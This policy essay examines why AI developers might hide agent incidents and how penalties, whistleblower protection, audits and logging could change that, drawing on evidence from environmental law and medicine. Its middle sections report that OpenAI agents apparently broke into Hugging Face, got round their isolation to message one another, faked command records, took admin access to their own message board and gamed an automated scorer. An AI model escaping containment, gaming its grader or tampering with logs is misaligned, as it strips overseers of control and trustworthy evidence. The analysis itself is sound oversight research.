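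This would look very strange in a criminal court, where an email proving that executives knew about a violation normally leads to a heavier sentence. Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose "inverse negligence", an extra fine for harms that a company would have fixed if it had known about them. For AI developers, an obvious candidate for this fine is a test environment left connected to the internet, since any developer that noticed would disconnect it.

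Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, prefer to combine a high penalty for every violation with separate reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that did all three would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an incident did $5 million of harm and had a 10% chance of detection, the company would owe $50 million. The high starting penalty discourages companies from remaining ignorant of violations, and the amount left after the reductions gives them a reason to prevent incidents.

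Existing law contains milder versions of the same idea. Under Britain's self-driving vehicle offence, which requires no proof of knowledge, a company that has searched its records properly has a better defence. Under Delaware company law, directors can be liable to shareholders if they "should have known" about violations and made no good-faith effort to stop them, according to Cravath's *A Primer on Corporate Investigations*. The shareholders must also show that this failure caused their losses, which would be difficult if the incident harmed only outsiders.

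### What prison adds

Shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the company, but executives decide whether to report. Suppose the executive in charge owns 0.4% of the shares. Reporting costs the company $100 million, so her share is $400,000. Staying silent costs the company $15 million on average, so her share is $60,000. If nothing else mattered, she would be $340,000 better off on average by hiding the incident.

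Because the executive gains much less than the company, a much smaller personal punishment can deter her. With p at 0.1, if half of the concealments that come to light end with the executive in prison, the threat deters her if she would give up more than $6.8 million to avoid prison. If only one in ten does, she would have to be willing to give up more than $34 million.

Her job may matter more than her shares. *Moral* (Today's General Counsel, 2019) describes research on American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated for fraud. Those that disclosed the investigation lost share value and often fired their chief executives, even when the Commission took no action. If reporting would certainly cost the executive a job worth $5 million to her, and discovery would cost her it later, the $6.8 million becomes about $97 million. Protecting people from dismissal when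 they report could therefore encourage reporting as much as a longer sentence would.

A fine on the executive is much weaker than prison because the company can repay her. Admati and colleagues consider two ways of doing so. The company could give her more shares, so that profitable misconduct is worth the fine, but in their numerical example this would cost shareholders about eleven times the fine. Promising to pay the fine is far cheaper, and such promises are common. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has agreed to indemnify its directors and executive officers as fully as Delaware law allows. Delaware excludes deliberate crimes from insurance cover, but only after a court ruling that can no longer be appealed, and few cases get that far.

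Nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence. The company can pay her more in advance for taking the risk and hire excellent defence lawyers, but Admati and colleagues accept that prison could still deter strongly. They doubt that it often does, because governments have been reluctant to prosecute executives and have often lost when they tried. Iwasaki makes a similar point about senior executives, who may have set the policy behind a crime without taking part in the conduct that is easiest to prove.

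The threat of prison also gives the executive a personal reason to stay ignorant. A duty on engineers to report incidents internally would counter this, because once an engineer has emailed her about a break-in, she can't say nobody told her. Penalties on the company remain useful because the company pays for the monitoring and decides who reads the results. Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, concludes that deterring corporate crime generally requires both individual and corporate liability.

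### Companies that turned themselves in

The best evidence on what makes companies report their own violations comes from American environmental law. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces or waives fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and fix them. The original policy waived the entire punitive part of the fine if the company had found the violation through systematic auditing, reported it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003.

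In *Turning Themselves In*, the same two researchers assembled data on these disclosures and found more of them among facilities that inspectors had recently visited, that had recently faced enforcement action, or that the EPA had singled out for closer attention. Larger facilities also disclosed more. The model predicts this pattern if recent contact with a regulator raises a company's estimate of p.

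They also found some evidence that facilities disclosed more in states that gave them immunity from penalties, but no evidence that facilities disclosed more in states that only kept audit documents out of court. In terms of the model, immunity clearly reduces R. Keeping documents out of court may reduce it much less, since the regulator still learns about the violation.

Other results are less favourable. A comparison of 551 companies that used the policy in 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. The disclosed violations were also mostly minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies typically disclosed smaller problems than the EPA discovered itself, and more often paperwork failures than emissions.

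Some of these disclosures may have been tactical. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, a study of hazardous waste facilities, found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more and may have done so to reduce later inspections. Toffel and Short found that regulators did pay less attention to facilities after they disclosed, especially those with good records. They also found that compliance improved at the facilities that disclosed, which suggests that many disclosures were more than an attempt to avoid scrutiny. An AI regulator would still be unwise to treat regular reports of trivial incidents as proof that a developer was hiding nothing serious.

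None of this research tests a penalty for concealment directly. The EPA varied the discount for confessing and the attention it gave to facilities, not the punishment for hiding a violation. The results are therefore better evidence about R and p than about C.

*Coming Forward* followed more than 2,500 listed American companies over eight years, during which 170 voluntarily corrected earnings they had misreported. Companies were more likely to do this under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do it in response to formal regulatory sanctions. The effect of sanctions seems to contradict the model unless companies saw them as punishment for misreporting, which would raise R. A penalty aimed only at hiding the error might have had a different effect. Anthropic's decision to search its records after OpenAI's announcement resembles the companies' response to industry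 pressure.

### Certainty and severity

Even for a company that considers only costs, raising p deters silence more than raising C by the same proportion. If p is 0.1, L is $150 million and C is $300 million, silence costs $45 million on average. Doubling C raises that to $75 million, while doubling p raises it to $90 million, because discovery also brings the lawsuits and lost customers counted in L.

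Research on real offenders suggests a larger difference. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does, and that lengthening already long sentences deters little additional crime. Most of that research concerns street crime. Executives have more time to think about the consequences and more to lose from a first conviction, so a short sentence could deter them more than it deters a burglar.

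The evidence on companies themselves is thinner. Sally Simpson and colleagues covered dozens of studies of corporate deterrence in a 2014 systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. Laws and punishments had weak or inconsistent effects when authorities used them alone. Combining several measures, such as inspections, penalties and advice, reduced offending most consistently. Many of the studies were weak and few dealt with reporting, so the review can't settle whether a candour offence would work, but it gives reason to doubt that one would achieve much without inspectors.

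Later research by Short and Toffel is consistent with this. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, they found that surveillance by regulators does more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves. In the same article, the law professor James Salzman says there is plenty of evidence that "big sticks lead to better compliance", so the finding is not an argument for abolishing penalties.

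Very large penalties are also limited by what a company can pay. A start-up worth $200 million couldn't pay an $850 million penalty in full. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* argues that if a single violation could destroy a company however well it had monitored its staff, the company may monitor less, because more monitoring would reduce the danger without removing it. Smaller AI developers might reason the same way, while the largest could pay the fine.

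### Reputation, motives and unclear law

In the model, R, L and C are sums of money that the company knows in advance. Reputation makes all three hard to estimate. A frank report may frighten customers or reassure them, and a criminal conviction can do reputational damage on top of the fine. Buell (2022), in *A Restatement of Corporate Criminal Liability's Theory and Research Agenda*, thinks the strongest case for prosecuting companies rests on this effect, but says researchers know too little about how it works and whose opinion matters. If he is right, a $1 million criminal fine could deter more than a $1 million civil penalty, though nobody can say how much more.

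People also tell the truth for reasons other than money. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) argues that law deters partly by expressing condemnation, which changes what employees regard as acceptable. An engineer who learns that hiding an incident is a crime may refuse to help, even if she thinks prosecution is very unlikely. Such motives may also explain some of the disclosures of 2026. Anthropic told two organisations about break-ins they had not noticed, perhaps because it thought this was right, because it wanted a reputation for candour, or because it expected the break-ins to come out anyway. Outsiders can't tell which, and a new criminal penalty would affect each motive differently.

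Unclear law also weakens the penalty, and this effect is easier to calculate. If a company thinks there is only a 50% chance that a court would consider the incident reportable, it will count only half of C. In the first example, with p at 0.1, the necessary penalty doubles from $850 million to $1.7 billion. If the company puts the chance at 10%, the penalty has to be $8.5 billion. Californian officials did not consider even the Hugging Face break-in reportable, so a developer with a similar incident could reasonably put the chance in California below 10%.

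## Who would discover a concealed incident

The chance that a hidden AI incident comes to light depends on who has evidence of it besides the developer's management. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, that organisation has records the developer can't delete. But the only evidence of an agent misbehaving on the developer's own machines may be in the company's logs and its employees' memories.

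Research on fraud gives some idea of who exposes companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came out between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, regulators outside the financial markets 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission only 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

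Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to expose fraud. American law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from companies that defraud it, which matters most in healthcare because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries.

The study covers only frauds that were exposed, so it can't show how many never are. The one-in-three estimate that Admati and colleagues cite comes from later work by the same economists. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Much more fraud then surfaced at those companies than at others. The comparison implies that ordinary scrutiny catches only about a third of frauds, or less if the extra scrutiny also missed some. AI incidents may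 be even harder to find, because listed companies must publish accounts that outsiders can check, while no developer has to publish its agents' logs.

### What employees can report

An engineer who monitors agents can read the logs and may know that a colleague switched off an alarm. If she speaks out, she could lose her job and, at a young company, shares worth more than her salary. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

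California and the EU now protect some people who report AI risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add federal protection, and a matching bill is before the House.

| | California, SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Cover breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |
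| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| What they can report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security flaw that exposes AI technology to theft, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
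| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The company or an authority; the public in some circumstances | Federal officials, Congress and managers |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors and officers every quarter, which makes it harder for executives to stay ignorant. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

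The EU's rules cover more people and allow a whistleblower to go public if, for example, the authorities fail to act in time. But many of the engineers who run these tests work in California, and a European court could not easily get them their jobs back. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, including weak protection for whistleblowers.

More seriously, a high reporting threshold also weakens whistleblower protection. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told California's attorney general in August about the Medicare breach. SB 53 would probably not have protected her, because OpenAI had probably not violated it and a few files from a statistics portal are not a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but she would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that somebody had broken a law. A withholding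 offence with a lower threshold could therefore help even without prosecutions, because an employee who revealed a hidden incident would be reporting a crime.

None of the nine known cases is publicly known to have come from an employee, although newspapers rarely identify their sources.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had done.

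The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warn in the letter that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

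Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality policy while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce its policy most strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages. In ABC News's reporting, neither side says the researchers exposed a hidden incident.

The case reveals a gap in the law. SB 53 protects employees who speak to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not those who speak to an outside evaluator such as METR. An engineer who thinks management is misleading an evaluator therefore takes a risk by telling the evaluator so, even if she could safely tell the attorney general.

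### What METR was able to see

METR had unusually good access to the evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion, though OpenAI controlled most of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, including the models' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

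From this they worked out how the attack had grown. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate through a software storage system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test.

The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though roughly 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model. METR noticed errors in Sol's analysis and could not rule out that Sol had lied.

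Besides limiting the dates, OpenAI agreed the questions in advance, and they did not include whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general account of the terms. As a safeguard, METR opened the report with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text disclosing it, and said it had not. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

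OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate its key findings. But CrowdStrike and the other outsiders all arrived by invitation after the incident was public. An evaluator in that position can correct a company's account of a known incident, but is unlikely to discover an incident that the company wants to hide.

Future evaluators may see more. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees', and that OpenAI supports mandatory independent verification under a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act. An evaluator with permanent access to the logs could find an incident nobody had mentioned, but would still need the right to report it without the developer's permission.

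Firms that run tests for developers may see an incident as it happens. But they depend on developers for work, and an escape during a test may be partly their fault. According to Neely, after agents attacked its website, Epoch AI proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards.

### Auditors by the end of December

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls it "nonbinding", so a company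 that missed the deadline would apparently face no legal penalty.

The companies are hiring auditors before settling what the auditors should check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. An auditor who only confirms that a developer has a monitoring policy would learn nothing about a hidden incident. Reading logs at random would not help much either. Anthropic's first search in 2026 covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. If each had appeared in a single transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any. Auditors would do better to run their own automated search over all the logs.

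AI auditors also need someone to report their findings to. American law requires the auditors of listed companies' accounts to tell management about likely illegal acts. If the company fails to deal with a serious one, the auditor may have to report it to the SEC. The accord creates no comparable legal duty for AI auditors, who could find an incident and tell only the client that pays them.

### Victims who cannot identify the intruder

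Hugging Face discovered its own break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that on 16 July it disclosed an attack that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

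A victim may see that a program entered its systems without being able to tell whose it was. The victim's logs record an internet address, the account the intruder used and the commands it ran. The address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents used a staging ground on Modal, another company's cloud service. If the agent stole a password, the account belongs to somebody innocent. The commands may suggest that an AI model was involved, but criminals use the same models as everyone else, and they can also run models on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that models run this way could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

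If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face's breach would still have been public, but OpenAI's part in it might not have been. Investigators might have traced the breach to OpenAI through the cloud company, which has billing records and must answer a subpoena. Probably nobody would have tried to trace a smaller intrusion.

Many victims, including at least two of Anthropic's, never notice the intrusion. Those that do may not want to admit weak security. American data-breach laws generally require them to disclose an intrusion only if the intruder reached personal information, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed none.

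### Researchers, journalists and regulators

Outside researchers sometimes find incidents that the victim and the developer have missed or kept quiet, as they did at RubyGems. But if the developer disputes their account, the researchers can't settle the disagreement without the developer's logs.

Journalists rarely have their own technical evidence, so they depend on sources who do. They can still force a company to make a decision, as *The Wall Street Journal* did with Google, because a company that receives detailed questions knows the story may appear whatever it answers. The *Journal* probably heard about the Gemini break-ins from someone with inside knowledge, perhaps at the outside lab or one of the victims. A journalist's source may have broken a confidentiality agreement, and American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to officials or managers rather than to the press.

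Regulators have legal powers that journalists lack, but they usually need a reason to use them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach in August, a month after OpenAI had admitted to it. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and arrange its own tests of a model, but a test shows what the model can do now and would not reveal that a copy had escaped in the past. Regulators would be more likely to uncover something new if they routinely demanded a list of every incident since a given date, especially if a false answer were a crime.

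The White House's AI task force has made a similar demand without such a penalty. Hoefer reports that the task force told developers in October that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.

### Logs and agent attribution

Most of these people eventually need the developer's logs. GovAI's September brief recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to the company running it and specifying what data developers must preserve.

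Developers could make their agents' web requests easier to attribute, for example by adding a cryptographic signature that websites could check against a public key, or by publishing the internet addresses their agents use. Either method might have helped the State Department identify the source of the visa applications. They would do little to identify an agent that uses a stolen password to operate through somebody else's server.

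For those cases, the developer needs to record the exact time of each outgoing action so that an investigator can match it to the victim's logs. OpenAI's transcripts lacked these times. METR had only approximate start and end times for each agent, so it had to reconstruct when individual actions occurred, and it checked its method against 20 timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators be able to obtain activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. The law would also have to set how long developers must keep these records. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to keep certain logs for at least six months. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, so a developer that deleted all its logs after six months might never have found it.

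Agents can also damage the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, apparently all small experiments. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held their message board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages, but can't rule it out. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans and were mainly trying to fool the scorer. The records were at risk whatever the agents' motive. Federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, which in practice means keeping a copy where the agents cannot write to it.

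American federal law makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun. It does not generally require developers to create detailed logs, or prohibit them from deleting logs for other reasons.

### Incidents without an outside victim

The Hugging Face incident is the kind most likely to surface without a report, because hundreds of agents attacked a technology company that could recognise what was happening. A quiet intrusion into a small organisation is much less likely to surface, and the victim may never learn whose agent was responsible. Even so, a developer that conceals an incident with an outside victim has some reason to worry about discovery, because the victim or a researcher might re-examine the victim's logs.

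Incidents during training or internal use have no outside victim to report them. METR, citing a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own infrastructure after 13 July. Axios describes another case from OpenAI's own investigation, in which an agent exploited a flaw to copy the answer to its task and training rewarded it for succeeding. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the public would probably have learned of these incidents only from an employee, or from an evaluator with far more access than METR had.

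For incidents like these, the probability of discovery (p in the reporting calculation) may be close to zero, so even an enormous penalty for concealment would deter little. Protecting employees and preserving logs would raise p. A concealment penalty could apply only if legislators made such incidents reportable, as GovAI recommends.

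## Why incidents go unreported

Hospital staff fail to report most of the harm that medical care causes patients, mainly because they don't notice it or don't think it counts as a reportable incident. Nobody has measured underreporting by AI developers, so the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can check reports against patients' records.

### How researchers count unreported incidents

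Researchers can't tell from reports alone how many incidents went unreported, so they need a second, independent count of the same events. They usually get it by having nurses and doctors read patients' notes. The capture rate is how many of the known events were in the reporting system, as a share of the total.

Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, compared patients' notes with incident reports at a large English hospital. Nurses screened the notes of 1,006 admissions for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then read the notes that contained at least one. The researchers found 324 incidents, of which 270 appeared only in the notes, 21 only in the hospital's reporting system, and 33 in both. The reporting system therefore captured 54 incidents, or 17%. It captured only six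 of the 136 incidents that harmed a patient.

The true capture rate may be lower still, because some incidents escape both methods. Biologists who count fish have the same problem, and their solution works here too. The reviewers found 33 of the 54 reported incidents, or 61%. If they also found 61% of the unreported ones, the 303 incidents they found in the notes imply a total of

303 × 54 / 33 ≈ 496

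On that estimate, the reporting system held only 11% of incidents, and about 172 were found by neither method. The calculation assumes the two methods are independent, which is doubtful. If staff who keep careful notes also report more, the real total is higher. However, all 21 incidents the reviewers missed were minor, so most of the 172 probably were too.

The hospital also reported to England's national database relatively often, so other hospitals may have captured even less. Reading notes is slow and expensive, and often comes too late to ask the people involved what happened, according to *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a study that used the method.

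### Hospitals and prescription drugs

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) ran the same kind of test nationally in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors reviewed the records of a random sample of 780 Medicare patients and identified 302 cases of harm. Inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded these cases. The hospitals answered for 293 cases, of which their systems had recorded 40 (14%). Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

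Whether staff reported an event depended heavily on its type. They reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter problems. Falls happen in a moment, and hospitals train staff to report them, whereas infections develop over days.

A second survey covered patients discharged in October 2018. According to Advisory Board (2025), hospitals had missed 49% of 266 harmful events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, leaving 35% that they definitely captured. This is an improvement on the first survey's 14%, although the second survey explicitly counted events captured by other surveillance systems as well as by incident reports.

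Hospitals failed to report events they already knew about, which is the more relevant result for AI developers. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that the law required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but they had reported five. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths.

Some of these duties carried a financial penalty, since hospitals that don't routinely report certain events can lose 1% of their Medicare payments. Confusion about the rules seems to explain some of the missing reports. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the infection had developed more than three days after admission. Fifteen events is a small sample, and HHS OIG counted hospitals that didn't know whether they had reported an event as not having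 reported it. Even so, hospitals did not report most of these events, although they had detected them and had a legal duty to report them.

Side effects of prescription drugs also often go unreported. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), combined 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports of side effects with more intensive data collection. The median under-reporting rate was 94%. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was lower but still 85%.

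### Companies that report on their own products

An AI developer that reports an incident is reporting on its own product, so a medical device manufacturer is a closer comparison than a nurse who reports a side effect. The manufacturer must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have killed or seriously injured someone, or has malfunctioned.

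In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) studied 4.4 million adverse event reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each company said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. Companies filed 71% of the reports on time. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the number that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million, but this includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates. Of the reports with usable dates, 16% were late, and two-thirds of those took more than 180 days.

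Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports, with Becton Dickinson accounting for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). For one glucose monitor, the manufacturer steadily filed reports on time, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The company may have been holding them back, or the recall may have led it to review old complaints. Everhart and colleagues could not determine which, and they acknowledge that some companies may have needed time to verify events.

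According to MedTech Dive, BD said the reports came from a review of two million old service records that it carried out after an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD tops the list because it detected incidents late, rather than because it decided to withhold reports. It also means that a company that had never reread its records would have looked better, as is also true of AI developers.

The FDA can already pursue criminal prosecution over late reports, but this power evidently doesn't make every company report on time. Everhart and colleagues think weak enforcement may have led manufacturers to believe that the FDA would tolerate delay.

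Their study is seriously limited because it covers only reports that eventually arrived and relies on dates that the manufacturers supplied. The reports can also be wrong about what happened. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR)* cites an analysis that found companies and others had filed nearly a quarter of device-related deaths under another category, such as injury or malfunction.

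### The reasons people give

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies, mostly surveys, on why clinicians don't report side effects. Its best-known figure, 86%, is the share of studies in which "ignorance" appeared as a reason, not the share of clinicians who were ignorant. In those studies, an average of 38% of respondents gave that reason. The percentages below from this review are averages like the 38%. The other percentages describe the events that hospitals missed in the 2018 sample, as summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

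- **They did not notice.** Hospitals said that 20% of the missed events were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease.
- **They did not think it counted.** Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, often because they saw them as known complications. About one in six fell outside what the hospital normally recorded. Among clinicians, the 38% who cited ignorance included people who believed that only serious or unexpected reactions mattered and people who did not know how to report.
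- **They lacked time.** A third of clinicians cited lack of time, procrastination or lack of interest.
- **They expected nothing to change.** Some 24% thought that one case could not add to medical knowledge. In the few studies that raised the matter, 29% complained of hearing nothing back.
- **They feared blame.** About 20% worried about a lawsuit, and 27% lacked confidence or feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion.

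Fear probably deters people from reporting AI incidents more than these figures suggest. A doctor who reports a side effect seldom has to admit a mistake, but an engineer who reports an agent's escape may have to explain who left the network open. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, which also covers mistakes by staff, identifies a punitive workplace culture as a major deterrent. People who kept quiet out of fear may also tell researchers that they were too busy, because that sounds more respectable.

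### Which reasons a penalty could affect

A penalty for knowing concealment could affect only some of these reasons, which the table sorts by the five steps of an incident report.

| Step | Why it fails | Could a penalty for knowing concealment help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the incident | Nobody noticed, or the harm looked like something else | No | Monitoring and regular searches of records |
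| Recognising it as reportable | Staff thought it was normal, minor or outside the rules | Hardly | A clear threshold, with a list of examples |
| Reporting it on time | Staff were busy, afraid, or assumed a colleague would report it | Yes, though it could add to the fear | Short first notices, and staff with time to write them |
| Describing it truthfully and fully | The reporter wanted to avoid blame, or lacked the facts | Yes for lies, no for missing facts | Checks against the original records |
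| Learning from it | Nobody investigated, or the reporter heard nothing back | No | Investigators, and feedback to whoever reported |

The 2012 survey allows a rough estimate of how much a penalty could achieve. Hospital administrators said staff had probably not perceived 62% of all harmful events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. A perfect deterrent against knowing silence would have affected only the second group, raising the capture rate from 14% to 38%. That estimate is generous, because administrators suspected that many of those cases went unreported through lack of time or confusion over whose job it was to report them. In the later survey, hospitals said they should have captured 8% of the events they missed.

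These are the administrators' own judgements, and it is more comfortable for them to say that staff were confused than that staff hid incidents. But if the judgements are even roughly right, an offence that requires knowledge would not cover most underreporting in hospitals.

A penalty on the organisation that applies regardless of what its staff knew, like Britain's offence for self-driving vehicle companies, could do more, because it would give a company a reason to tell staff exactly what to report and to check that they do. The hospitals' success with patient falls suggests that staff respond to this sort of instruction. But none of the 34 hospitals whose administrators HHS OIG interviewed kept a list of the events that staff had to report.

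The threshold has to be set at the right level as well as being clear. Several hospitals in the 2018 sample required staff to record only events that led to serious injury or death, which is close to California's threshold for AI incidents in SB 53. Such a rule is easy to follow but leaves most of the harm unrecorded. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, recommends that policymakers first decide what a threshold is meant to achieve, and keep the ability to replace it if it stops working.

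Learning from reports was the weakest step. Of the 40 events in the 2012 survey that staff had reported, hospitals investigated 28 and changed their policies after five. A nurse could reasonably conclude from this that reporting is a waste of time.

### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harmful events in one year and staff report 14% of them, producing 140 reports. Five years later it has 800 harmful events and staff report 35%, producing 280. Reports have doubled even though harmful events have fallen by a fifth. Someone who saw only the reports could conclude that the hospital had become twice as dangerous.

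English regulators have used reporting rates to assess hospitals, but *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found no clear link between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate. If a new law made AI developers report more honestly, the first visible effect would be a jump in reported incidents, which a newspaper could easily present as evidence that the law had failed or that AI had become more dangerous. To find out whether incidents had increased or only the reporting of them, a regulator would need an independent count, ideally one made before the law took effect.

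Too many reports can also get in the way of learning. The safety researcher Carl Macrae argued in 2016 that health services had borrowed incident reporting from aviation but concentrated on collecting reports rather than investigating them. Staff end up submitting huge numbers of reports on minor or familiar events, and nobody has time to act on the important ones. The FDA's device database, for example, received about 3,600 manufacturers' reports a day in the period that Everhart and colleagues studied. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 75 people working eight hours a day, including weekends.

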